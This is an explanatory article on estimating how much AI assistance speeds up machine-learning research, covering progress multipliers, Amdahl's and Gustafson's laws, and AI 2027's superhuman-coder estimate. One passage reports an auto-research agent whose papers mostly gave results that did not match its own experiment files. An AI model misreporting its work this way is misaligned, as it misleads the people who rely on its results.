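# Estimating how much AI automation speeds up machine-learning research

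## What is being estimated, and the stages of machine-learning research

Companies that build AI systems use them in their own research to write code, monitor experiments, and sift results. Forecasters who want to know how fast AI will improve need to estimate how much this help speeds up research. No company runs a parallel research program without AI for comparison, so forecasters usually split research into stages, guess how much faster AI makes each stage, and combine the guesses into one figure.

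A much-discussed figure of this kind comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI development from April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, 30 times faster and in many copies. They supposed that coding would then go about 100 times faster, and guessed that research as a whole would go 5 times faster. Forecasters mostly argue about the gap between those two numbers, which depends on what the rest of research consists of and how much speeding up one part speeds up the whole.

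### The research loop

Machine-learning research consists largely of experiments. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different form of attention (the part of a language model that relates each word to the others) would use less computing power without making the model worse. The researcher plans a comparison, deciding which model to change, how large it should be, and what result would count as success. The researcher then writes and debugs the code, submits the job to a cluster of chips, and waits for the run to finish. After reading the results, the researcher decides whether to drop the idea, test it again, or try a larger run, and then repeats the process for the next experiment.

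For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. They described moving back and forth between the stages of research. When a bug appears in the middle of an experiment, the researcher forms a hypothesis about its cause and devises a small test for it, which creates a smaller loop within the main one. One interviewee expected a fairly complex training method to take about five rounds of debugging.

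A company also runs many of these loops at once, on shared chips. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, one big training run uses most of the computing power and N teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week and tests its code with even smaller runs in between. Ideas that work at one size move up to the next, and a few end up in the big run. While one team writes code or studies its latest results, the chips run another team's experiment.

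The actual split between the big run and the experiments may be quite different. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The other 90 percent went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model. Either way, faster coding does not shorten a run that is already under way. If every team finishes its code sooner, their next experiments will be ready sooner but will compete for the same machines.

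### Which stages interviewees expected AI to take over first

Owen's interviews date from August 2024, so their forecasts are out of date, but his list of stages is still useful. The interviewees' work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen divided the first four into smaller tasks and noted how easily AI might take over each one.

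| Stage | Task | Outlook in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning: research direction, ideas for improvements | Harder to automate |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning: experiment plans, priorities | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering: a first working version | Easier to automate |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering: making an existing system more efficient | Unclear |
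| Designing experiments | Debugging | Easier to automate |
| Running experiments | Spreading a training run over many chips | Unclear |
| Running experiments | Monitoring runs and fixing failures | Easier to automate |
| Analyzing results | Working out what the results mean | Harder to automate |

All eight expected automation over the following five years to center on implementation (coding and debugging). They disagreed about how far it would go. Two thought AI agents would carry out whole experiments from a plain-language description, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect on research.

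Owen's interviewees disagreed just as much about how much time such automation would save. He asked them to imagine an agent that could implement and run a well-defined experiment unaided. One said it would automate 60 percent of their time, while another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". Part of the difference comes from the work each person does. The first had spent at least a month implementing variants of attention, which is very nearly the task Owen described.

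Six of the eight stressed that planning is very important to a project, though it seems to take little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging take a lot of time. The stages are hard to weigh because the hours spent on a stage are a poor measure of what it contributes. Owen left open how automating tasks would translate into faster projects, and gave limits on computing power as one reason for doubt.

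The interviewees' predictions about the order of automation have held up well, but the cautious ones probably underestimated its pace. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, quote the head of the AI company Anthropic as saying that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI. That is one executive's account of his own industry, and it came less than two years into the five-year period Owen had asked about. Chan and colleagues also point to early signs of automation at the stage the interviewees thought hardest to automate. In one experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases they outdid human experts.

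### From one task to overall progress

A claim that AI makes research "five times faster" can refer to at least four things.

The narrowest measure is the speedup of a single task. If a piece of code that took ten hours to write now takes six minutes, the speedup is 100. The next is the speedup of a researcher, which is much smaller because the researcher also reads, plans, attends meetings and waits. A broader measure is the speedup of software progress, the improvement in AI that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods. The broadest is the speedup of overall AI progress, which also includes the gains from larger training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to larger training runs, so speeding up software alone speeds up overall progress by less.

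Surveys can easily switch between these quantities. Chan and colleagues propose asking staff at AI companies for the percentage speedup on a given task, the hours that AI tools save each week on that task, and how much faster AI progress will go over the next six months because of AI tools. A respondent could truthfully give a very large number for the first, a moderate one for the second and a small one for the third.

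AI 2027's figure of 5 refers to software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this measure the AI R&D progress multiplier (progress multiplier for short) and define it with a thought experiment that compares two versions of a leading AI company. The first works as usual, with AI helping its research, and the second may not use AI to speed up its research. Neither may increase its computing power by more than about 1 percent. The progress multiplier is the number of weeks the second version would need to match one week of the first version's progress. At a multiplier of 5, a company using AI makes a year of unaided progress in about ten and a half weeks.

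Under this definition, the company without AI may still use AI in what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a static role, such as a source of synthetic training data or the subject of an experiment. Banning those uses would stop much ordinary research on language models, and the comparison would no longer measure how much AI helps with research. The human workforce in the comparison is the one the company would have had if hiring had followed its earlier trend, so the baseline stays the same even if the company stops hiring because AI does the work. If AI leads a company to pursue different research altogether, the definition reduces that difference to the same single number, which loses information.

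Nobody can run this test, because it requires a second company that is identical except that it has no AI. The multiplier is therefore a guess about a counterfactual. Kokotajlo and Lifland have become more explicit about this: in December 2025 they added a notice that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and pointed readers to a newer model.

### Four notions of uplift

"Four times more productive" could mean several things, even when it describes only the work of a company's staff and leaves computing power aside. The question became pressing in 2026, when Anthropic reported a productivity gain of roughly 4x in its published assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues list that figure beside another survey's 1.4x to 2x. They say the upward trend is clear but the magnitudes are hard to interpret.

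Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from an AI safety organization, separates four readings:

- Serial labor acceleration is the factor by which every employee, without AI, would have to work faster to match what AI assistance gives. The speedup covers everything they do, including meetings and thinking.
- Parallel labor acceleration is the factor by which the workforce, without AI, would have to grow to match what AI assistance gives. The new people have the same mix of skills and knowledge as the old ones.
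- Current-work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The share of work done by AI is a percentage, such as the fraction of lines of code that AI wrote.

A hypothetical company with 100 researchers shows how much these can differ. Before AI, each researcher spent 20 hours a week on code and 20 on everything else. They still split their time this way, but with AI each now produces code in those 20 hours that would take 140 hours to write by hand. AI writes 90 percent of the lines.

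Coding has become seven times faster, so the 20 hours each person spent on it last week would have taken 140 without AI. Adding the 20 hours spent on everything else, the week's work would have taken 160 hours instead of 40, so current-work acceleration is 4. But much of the new code was written only because AI made it quick to write, such as an extra chart or a tool that one person used once. Suppose only 40 of the 140 hours' worth of code had any value. The useful output then equals 60 hours of unaided work, 40 on code and 20 on everything else. Employees without AI would have to work 1.5 times faster to match it, so serial labor acceleration is 1.5.

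Adding researchers helps less than speeding up the existing ones by the same factor, because people have to coordinate and some work cannot be split. Suppose this company's research speed grows with the square root of its workforce, so that four times as many people would double its speed. To match a serial gain of 1.5, the company would then need 2.25 times as many people, or 225 researchers.

| Measure | The same company's score |
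|---|---|
| Speedup of coding alone | 7 |
| Current-work acceleration | 4 |
| Parallel labor acceleration | 2.25 |
| Serial labor acceleration | 1.5 |
| Share of code written by AI | 90% |

A manager here could correctly report a gain of either 4 or 1.5. The share of work done by AI is the hardest measure to convert into the others. If it is counted in hours of unaided work instead of lines, AI did 126 of the 160 hours, or 79 percent. Neither percentage measures how much of the output anyone needed.

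Redwood Research thought a 4x serial speedup at Anthropic was very unlikely and guessed about 1.55x, with low confidence. It complained that Anthropic had released almost nothing about how it ran the survey behind the 4x figure. If Redwood Research had believed in a 4x serial speedup, its median forecast for the full automation of coding would have moved from four years away to roughly 1.3 years away.

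Serial labor acceleration differs from the progress multiplier because it describes the labor that goes into research rather than the progress that comes out. Redwood Research expects the two to match only if computing power for experiments grows by the same factor as the speed of the staff. The baselines also differ, since Redwood Research compares against no AI at all, or against AI from 2020, while Kokotajlo and Lifland, in their question about weeks, remove only AI from after 2024. Any contribution from the assistants of 2024 therefore counts only in Redwood Research's comparison.

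### The recipe

Most estimates of the progress multiplier follow some version of the same procedure.

1. List the stages of research.
2. Give each stage a weight, usually its share of researchers' time.
3. Give each stage a multiplier: how many times faster it runs with AI than without.
4. Combine the weights and multipliers into one figure.

The list of stages involves choices. Kokotajlo and Lifland use two stages, selecting experiments and implementing them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, sorts Owen's categories into tasks for research scientists and research engineers. It assigns "designing experiments" to the scientists and "analyzing results" to the engineers. In Owen's scheme, the design stage includes coding and debugging, which his interviewees thought easiest to automate, while analysis is among the hardest.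 A forecaster who combined the labels from one report with the expectations about automation from the other would give both stages the wrong multiplier. The list can also go out of date, because people whose code is written by AI may spend their days checking it, a task the list doesn't include.

There is little evidence for the weights. Toner and colleagues found little research on what AI research work consists of. Chan and colleagues propose software that would record how researchers divide their time, but someone still has to build it and settle the privacy questions. For the multipliers in step 3, people who use the tools can at least report on a stage they work in every day, but such reports can easily mislead, as the example of the company with the 90 percent share shows.

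Step 4 can matter more than the other steps, because two people could agree on every stage multiplier and still expect quite different futures. Toner and colleagues describe workshop participants talking past one another because they held different models of how automation proceeds. In one model, AI's contributions compound. In another, the tasks that AI cannot do hold back everything else. In a third, people keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do.

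Suppose coding and everything else each take half of a project's time, and AI makes coding 10 times faster and the rest 2 times faster. A forecaster who adds up the remaining time gets a twentieth of the original plus a quarter, or 0.3, which is a speedup of about 3.3. Another forecaster, who treats the 10 and the 2 as separate gains to the whole project and multiplies them, gets a speedup of 20. If AI made coding 20 times faster instead of 10, the first forecaster's estimate would rise only to about 3.6, a far smaller change than the one from switching to the second forecaster's method.

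## Adding up the time each stage takes: Amdahl's law

The forecaster who got a speedup of 3.3 by adding up the remaining time was using Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that when a machine splits a job among many processors, the part that has to run on one processor at a time limits how much the others can help. The same arithmetic applies to research if the stages follow one another and the amount of work stays the same.

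### The formula and an example

Suppose a stage takes four weeks of a ten-week project. If AI makes the stage twice as fast, it takes two weeks. Doing the same for every stage, adding up the new times and dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speedup. The length of the project cancels out, which leaves

overall speedup = 1 / (w₁/m₁ + w₂/m₂ + … + wₙ/mₙ)

where w is a stage's share of the original time and m is its stage multiplier. The shares must add up to 1. *Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (2025), a Spanish text on computer performance, derives the rule for a single improved part and then extends it to several.

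If AI speeds up only one stage, and that stage takes a share f of the total time, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of a stage that takes 20 percent of the time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and making it infinitely fast would give a factor of 1.25.

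In a hypothetical ten-week research project, coding takes 40 percent of the time, waiting for experiments 40 percent and analysis 20 percent. AI makes coding 100 times faster but helps much less with the other two stages.

| Stage | Weeks without AI | Stage multiplier | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Waiting for experiments | 4 | 1.2 | 3.33 |
| Analysis | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
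| Whole project | 10 | 2.1 | 4.71 |

Coding now takes less than two hours in total, so speeding it up further would save almost nothing. Infinitely fast coding would raise the overall speedup only from 2.12 to 2.14, and coding that was just 10 times faster would already give 1.97. A small improvement elsewhere would help far more. If the multiplier for waiting rose from 1.2 to 2, the overall speedup would be almost 3.

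Removing coding altogether would save only four of the ten weeks, so averaging the three multipliers by time share, which gives about 41, overstates the overall speedup.

### How much time the stages really take

A forecaster who starts with an overall speedup can use the formula to calculate what share of the original time the accelerated stage took. One commenter on an online forum guessed that making coding three times faster would speed up algorithmic progress by perhaps 30 percent. At a speedup of 1.3, the work takes 77 percent of the original time, a saving of 23 percent. Tripling the speed of coding saves two thirds of the time spent on it, so the guess implies that coding took about 35 percent of the original total.

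The commenter said they were unsure of the figure. A guess of 20 percent would have implied a coding share of 25 percent, and a guess of 40 percent a share of 43 percent. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't change how long the other stages take and that progress is proportional to the number of finished projects.

The few available estimates of each stage's share of project time come from work rather different from AI research. *A Study on the Importance of and Time Spent on Different Modeling Steps*, by Munson, surveyed 57 practitioners between February 2010 and January 2011. The median answers were 20 percent of a project for collecting data, 20 percent for preparing it, and 14 percent for building the model. On those figures, even instant model building would make a project only 1.16 times faster. But most of the respondents were applying machine learning to fields such as medicine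 and finance, and Munson asked them to leave out computer time, the stage of AI research that forecasters argue about most.

Projects also varied a great deal. For most respondents, one or two stages took up much of the time, and some objected that it is hard to say how long each stage takes because the stages repeat so often. A single set of shares for a whole company would hide this variation.

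More recent timings for AI agents come from *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which three agents carried out computer-science projects from idea to finished paper. The agents took 13.0, 6.8 and 4.1 hours, and each spent most of its time on experiments. This is roughly what the formula predicts when coming up with ideas and writing the text take little time, although the experiment stage here includes writing the code.

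In 77 percent of the fastest agent's papers, however, the reported results did not match the files from its own experiments, so it was not doing the same work as the other agents. Amdahl's law compares two ways of doing the same job, and an agent that skips part of the job will look fast by this measure.

### One project and a whole laboratory

The formula describes how long one project takes. A company also needs to know how many experiments all its teams can finish in a week, and that depends on the chips they share.

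Suppose a laboratory's coders can prepare 10 experiments a week and its chips can run 12. The laboratory finishes 10 a week, because its slowest stage limits its output. If AI makes coding 100 times faster, the coders can prepare 1,000, but the chips can still run only 12, so output rises by a factor of 1.2. If the chips had been fully busy from the start, faster coding would not have raised output.

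This can make AI look more useful to one researcher than it is to the company. Suppose 30 researchers each have one experiment in progress. The laboratory finishes 10 a week, so each experiment takes three weeks on average, half of it spent coding. If only one researcher gets an AI that codes almost instantly, that researcher's experiment takes a week and a half and the speedup is 2, as the formula predicts. If all 30 get it, the chips finish 12 a week and each experiment takes two and a half weeks. The speedup falls to 1.2 because everyone waits longer for the chips.

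Even without a queue, a faster stage may save no time. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that stages overlap in real work. If a chip design is ready before a compulsory review's scheduled date, finishing it earlier does not bring the review forward.

A company can also speed up one project at the expense of others by giving it more chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company's most valuable team going from 20 percent of the computing power to all of it. They guess that today this would make the team only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team was coding. They expect the team would go about 5 times faster if it had a superhuman coder.

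The time-share formula shows what those guesses assume. If five times as many chips cut each run to a fifth of its length, a speedup of 1.5 implies that runs take about 42 percent of the team's time. For the speedup to reach 5 once coding is instant, coding would have to account for all of the other 58 percent. If analysis and planning took up 20 of those percentage points and did not get faster, the speedup would be only about 2.2. The guess of 5 therefore depends on there being very little work besides coding and running experiments.

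### Newman's objection to AI 2027

AI 2027 forecasts two more milestones after the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. The first is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better at AI research than the best human. The second is artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the progress multiplier to rise from 5 to 2,000 across these four milestones.

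Steve Newman, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, added up their estimates and found that humans without AI or additional computing power would need well over a century to reach the last milestone. The forecast compresses this work into a few years. He argued that such large speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of research. The time-share formula gives the amount of work that AI could leave at its old speed, even if it did everything else instantly:

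| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Largest share left at the old speed | Out of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 8 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% | 1.6 hours |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | about 10 minutes |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | about 1 minute |

Newman thought the forecast left out much of what AI companies do, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. He gave an example with 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1 percent of the work. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but helps little with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. This limit would rule out the two largest multipliers in the table, but not 5 and 25.

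Several commenters replied that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued that AI reaches a milestone only when its weakest relevant skill is good enough. A superhuman AI researcher must be better than people at whatever task would otherwise slow the research, and be 30 times faster. One commenter applied this to the 200 activities. If AI is as good as people at the last 10 but does them 30 times faster, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 100 times to 3,000 times.

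Newman answered that speed is little use when quality is too low, so even many fast copies of an AI that chooses experiments badly might contribute very little. The reply was that an AI with this weakness would not yet be a superhuman AI researcher.

Another commenter thought Amdahl's law could favor AI. Suppose 199 tasks would each take humans one year, and one would take them 100 years. An AI that was half as fast as people at some of the short tasks but 100 times faster at the long one could finish everything in two years if the tasks ran in parallel. Newman objected that no single task holds up AI research that much.

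In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that the law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. But he noted that a milestone requiring so many skills may take longer to reach. Lifland expected the skills to arrive fairly close together, because he thought a coding task lasting months is often as vague and hard to check as other kinds of research, so AI might not master long coding tasks much earlier than the other skills. Newman still found the very large multipliers hard to believe, but acknowledged that his intuition could be wrong.

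The commenters were right about the definitions, but the definitions cover only the work that people or AI do. When Kokotajlo and Lifland measure whether an AI is 30 times faster, they exclude the time it spends waiting for experiments. If an AI did all the coding and analysis in the ten-week project above 30 times faster but the waiting took just as long, the project would take 4.2 weeks. That is a speedup of 2.4, far below 25.

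A commenter made a similar point by comparing AI research with pure mathematics, which needs no experiments. The commenter expected that enough fast copies of the best mathematicians would make mathematics progress more than 1,000 times faster. An argument against large multipliers in AI research would therefore have to be about computing power.

### When better experiments can beat the limit

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of the objection. Critics argue that if AI does not speed up a task that takes 10 percent of researchers' time, research can go at most 10 times faster. In reply, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined an AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but doesn't make them any quicker to carry out. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 2, yet progress could more than double if the experiments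 were much better.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) explains that Gustafson's law covers the case where the work grows. If people keep spending a share P of their time on a task that has become N times faster, they do (1 − P) + P × N times as much work as before.

In the 100-researcher company described earlier, AI made half of the work seven times faster. Gustafson's law gives the company's current-work acceleration as 0.5 + 3.5 = 4. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.75 for a project with the same mix of work as before. Useful output rose by a factor of only 1.5, because extra work helps to the extent that its results are worth having.

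Suppose a researcher takes five hours to choose an experiment and five to carry it out. If AI makes the choice instantly, the researcher can run twice as many experiments, which is the most that faster choosing can achieve. If each experiment is also three times as valuable, progress is six times faster. Even if choosing still took five hours, the more valuable experiments would make progress three times faster. This exceeds the limit of 2 because that limit applies to the number of experiments, not their average value.

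Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude that choosing experiments that are N times more valuable raises the progress multiplier N times, "regardless of the rest of the research process". This is too broad if every result still needs a step that AI has not sped up. Suppose each useful improvement takes 100 hours: 90 on experiments, most of which fail, and 10 on a final test with human raters. An AI that chose better experiments might cut the 90 hours by avoiding many of the failures. Each improvement would still need 10 hours of testing, so progress could be at most 10 times faster. If the AI found larger improvements instead, the same 10 hours of testing would confirm a bigger gain.

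| Improvement in the choice of experiments | Speedup if AI avoids failures | Speedup if AI finds larger improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 | 3 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 100 |

Some steps of this kind clearly exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data to remove much of the delay in work that depends on human data. Their view that better thinking can get more out of experiments also has some support. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine 900 times as much thinking power. The main conclusions were that limits on computing power for experiments would probably hold research back, but that AI could probably extract significantly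 more insights from experiments.

Human judgment could be another step that every result needs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models projects in which people must make a fixed share of the decisions and check some of the AI's work. Better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but a project twice as large still takes twice as much human effort. The model assumes this proportionality, so it cannot show that real research works the same way. Liang suggests that the most likely exception is AI that can learn during a project.

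Newman also doubted that AI would learn to choose experiments well until long after it could run them. Lifland disagreed, pointing to early signs that AI could take over such choices. This dispute has little effect on AI 2027's first multiplier, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate excludes any help with choosing experiments. In the ten-week project, instant coding with no other help from AI gives a speedup of 1.7, so their figure of 5 has to come mostly from using the extra code to get more out of the same chips.

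## Multiplying separate gains: AI 2027's estimate for a superhuman coder

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that skeptics of AI 2027 argue that the need for chips to run experiments slows the search for better algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that bottlenecks remain once coding is fast. Their estimate for the superhuman coder consists of five guesses about what a company could do with almost unlimited code despite those bottlenecks.

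By definition, a superhuman coder makes coding at least 30 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated about 100, without a calculation, because the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher on 5 percent of its computing power, and each copy is as good as the best coder rather than the average one. The exact number hardly matters, because it does not enter the multiplication that follows, and a guess of 50 or 1,000 would also have meant that coding takes almost no time.

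### Concentrating the chips on the best project

The largest of the five factors is flexible prioritization, Kokotajlo and Lifland's term for temporarily giving all the chips to the most valuable project. It builds on their guess that a team going from 20 percent of the chips to all of them would become about 5 times faster with a superhuman coder, compared with 1.5 times today.

AI 2027 estimates that the company would gain a factor of 1.5 to 3. It does not show how it got from one team's fivefold gain to this range, but an example helps show what the range requires. Suppose five teams share the chips equally, and a week of their work is worth 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 points, 25 in total. If the company gave all its chips to the best team today, that team would produce 15 points a week and the others nothing, so the company would lose 10 points. With a superhuman coder, the best team would produce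 50 points, twice what all five teams produced before.

The gain is 2 because the best project is worth twice as much as the average one. If every project were worth 5 points a week, the company would gain nothing by concentrating its chips. If the favored team becomes 5 times faster, a range of 1.5 to 3 is therefore a guess that the best project is worth 1.5 to 3 times as much as the average. If analysis and planning limited the team's speedup to the 2.2 calculated in the previous section, it would produce only 22 points, and the company would do better to keep all five teams running.

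The gain might also be temporary. Once the favored team has run its most promising experiments, its next ones may be no more valuable than the other teams' experiments.

### Getting more out of the same chips

Three of the other factors concern how much a company learns from a given amount of computing power.

**Smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).** When chips are scarce, using less computing power on one experiment lets the next start sooner, so teams will look for ways to shrink their experiments. Some experiments lose most of their value when they shrink, but others do not. The company can also put more effort into research that needs few chips, such as building complicated scaffolds (software around a language model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks). If half of the chip time goes to experiments that teams can cut to a third of their size, the chips will get through the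 same set of experiments 1.5 times as fast.

**Less waste (1.2 to 2 times).** AI coders could check every experiment for bugs before it starts, watch it as it runs, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also rewrite the code so that the chips spend less time idle. Kokotajlo and Lifland say even medium-sized experiments at leading companies often run overnight with nobody watching. If the whole gain came from removing waste, a factor of 1.2 would mean about 17 percent of chip time is wasted, and a factor of 2 would mean half of it is. A company could compare these figures with its own records.

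**Fancier experiments (1.1 to 1.5 times).** With more code available, a team can test several variables in one experiment or rule out more alternative explanations for a result. The team runs the same number of experiments but learns more from each one.

Multiplying makes sense for gains like these because each one acts on what the others have already improved. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, and 60 of them produce usable results. Smaller experiments raise the total to 150, and better checking raises the usable share from 60 to 90 percent. The company now gets 135 usable results a month, 2.25 times as many as before, which is the product of two separate gains of 1.5.

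The fifth factor, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at 0.8 to 1, accounts for a possible slowdown from AI copies sharing the same blind spots. Human engineers differ from one another, so a colleague can often spot a mistake that whoever wrote the code has missed. Copies of one AI may all miss the same mistake. They can still ask the human staff for help, and Kokotajlo and Lifland found it hard to say whether this problem would slow research at all.

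### Combining the five guesses

For gains that multiply, the natural single figure for each factor is the geometric midpoint of its range, which is the square root of the product of the low and high ends. For a range of 1.5 to 3, this is 2.12, which is above the low end and below the high end by the same factor, 1.41.

| Factor | Range | Midpoint | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5–3 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
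| Smaller experiments | 1.2–2 | 1.55 | 3.29 |
| Less waste | 1.2–2 | 1.55 | 5.09 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1–1.5 | 1.28 | 6.54 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8–1 | 0.89 | 5.85 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland report a total of 5.8, with a 90 percent range of 3.4 to 10. Their text refers to four estimates, but reproducing these figures requires all five.

AI 2027 combines the five factors in Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges as well as single numbers. Guesstimate uses a Monte Carlo method, which means that it picks a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times (5,000, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*). Leaving out the lowest and highest 5 percent of the results gives the 90 percent range.

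The user also has to choose how likely the different values in a range are. The published figures fit a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where doubling and halving are steps of equal size. Guesstimate's *Input Types* explains that, for this distribution, the tool treats the ends of a range as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The range of 1.5 to 3 for flexible prioritization therefore leaves a 5 percent chance of a gain below 1.5 and a 5 percent chance of one above 3. If all values in a range were equally likely and values outside it were impossible, the middle of the results would be about 6.4 instead of 5.8.

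### Why the range is only 3.4 to 10

Multiplying the five low ends gives 1.9, and the five high ends give 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland's reported range is much narrower because the simulation picks each factor independently, so a high value for one usually comes with middling or low values for some of the others. The chance that all five fall below their low ends in the same trial is about 1 in 3.2 million.

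For lognormal factors the range can be worked out without a simulation. A forum post, *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo*, gives the formula

R = exp(√((ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + … + (ln rₙ)²))

where each r is the high end of a factor's range divided by the low end, and R is the same ratio for the product. For flexible prioritization r is 2, and for the other factors it is 1.67, 1.67, 1.36 and 1.25. This makes R about 2.9. A range centered on 5.85 whose high end is 2.9 times its low end runs from 3.4 to 10, as reported.

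The post also has an example with three factors, each with a high end 100 times its low end. Multiplying the extremes gives a product whose high end is a million times its low end, while the formula gives a ratio of about 2,900. FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016) calls multiplying best cases and worst cases "quite incorrect" for this reason. But *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo* says that multiplying the extremes is correct in one case, when the factors are almost perfectly correlated.

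The five factors are probably correlated. If a company already uses its chips very efficiently, it will have less waste to remove and perhaps fewer experiments it can shrink. If the AI coders are poor at judging whether an experiment has gone wrong, they will be worse both at stopping failed runs and at designing complicated ones. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of factors (on the logarithmic scale) would leave the midpoint unchanged but widen the 90 percent range to about 2.4 to 14.

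| Relationship between the factors | 90 percent range |
|---|---|
| Independent | 3.4–10 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 2.4–14 |
| All high or all low together | 1.9–18 |

The same two people also made all five guesses, so any general optimism would affect every factor. If each midpoint were 10 percent too high, the product would be 61 percent too high, and the correct total would be about 3.6. Running more trials would not reveal this, since the simulation uses only the ranges its users enter.

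### Which guesses matter most

We can see how much each guess matters by removing one factor at a time, or halving its effect, while keeping the others at their midpoints.

| Factor changed | Total without it | Total with half its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Smaller experiments | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Less waste | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Fancier experiments | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Lack of diversity | 6.5 | 6.2 |

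Flexible prioritization has the largest effect. Without it, the total falls by more than half, to below the low end of the published range. If companies already give their best projects most of the chips, or if the best project is hard to identify in advance, the multiplier is probably closer to 3 than to 6.

Smaller experiments and less waste together contribute a factor of 2.4, slightly more than flexible prioritization does. Without them, the total would fall from 5.8 to 2.4. Fancier experiments and lack of diversity nearly cancel each other out, so removing both would lower the total only to 5.1.

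Better evidence about one factor would not make the total much more certain. Even if a company knew that flexible prioritization would give a factor of exactly 2.12, the 90 percent range for the total would still be 3.9 to 8.8.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a reason for each factor but almost no data. When they mention unattended experiments, for example, they give no figure for the computing power lost. They qualify their ranges with words such as "maybe" and "guess", and say they do not know what the overall speedup will be. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the multipliers in AI 2027 came from rough calculations and surveys, and that the forecast is very sensitive to them. The surveys shaped only the multipliers for more advanced AI, so the one for the superhuman coder came from rough calculations alone.

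### From 5.8 to 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5 after listing several considerations that the multiplication leaves out. Some are reasons for a higher number. A superhuman coder would help researchers somewhat in choosing experiments. It could also build richer and more varied training environments (the simulated tasks on which AI systems practice), with better rewards for good performance. These environments would improve the trained models directly, even if researchers learned nothing new from them.

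AI 2027 also gives reasons for a lower number. The same method gave an implausibly high figure for the superhuman AI researcher, which reduced confidence in the method. There may also be unforeseen bottlenecks, and the time people need for thinking, analysis and planning might limit progress earlier than expected.

The ten-week project from the previous section roughly shows when analysis would become a problem. Researchers spent four weeks coding and two weeks on analysis. If they no longer have to code, they can spend all six weeks on analysis, three times as long as before. At the midpoints, smaller experiments and less waste yield 2.4 times as many usable results, so the researchers could just about keep up. At the high ends of both ranges, there would be four times as many results, more than they could analyze unless AI helped with that too. This assumes that people who used to write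 code are equally good at interpreting experiments, and that each result takes as long to interpret as before.

Kokotajlo and Lifland did not assign numbers to these considerations, so the step from 5.8 to 5 is another judgment. They call the result "just a guess" and warn that research could go substantially faster or slower.

AI 2027 also warns that the range of 3.4 to 10 covers only "within-model uncertainty", meaning doubt about the size of the five factors. It assumes that the list is complete and that multiplying is the right way to combine them. A sixth factor could represent everything the list leaves out. If its 90 percent range were one half to 2, the midpoint would stay at 5.85, but the total's range would widen to about 2.4 to 14, even if all the factors were independent.

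### A product without a ceiling

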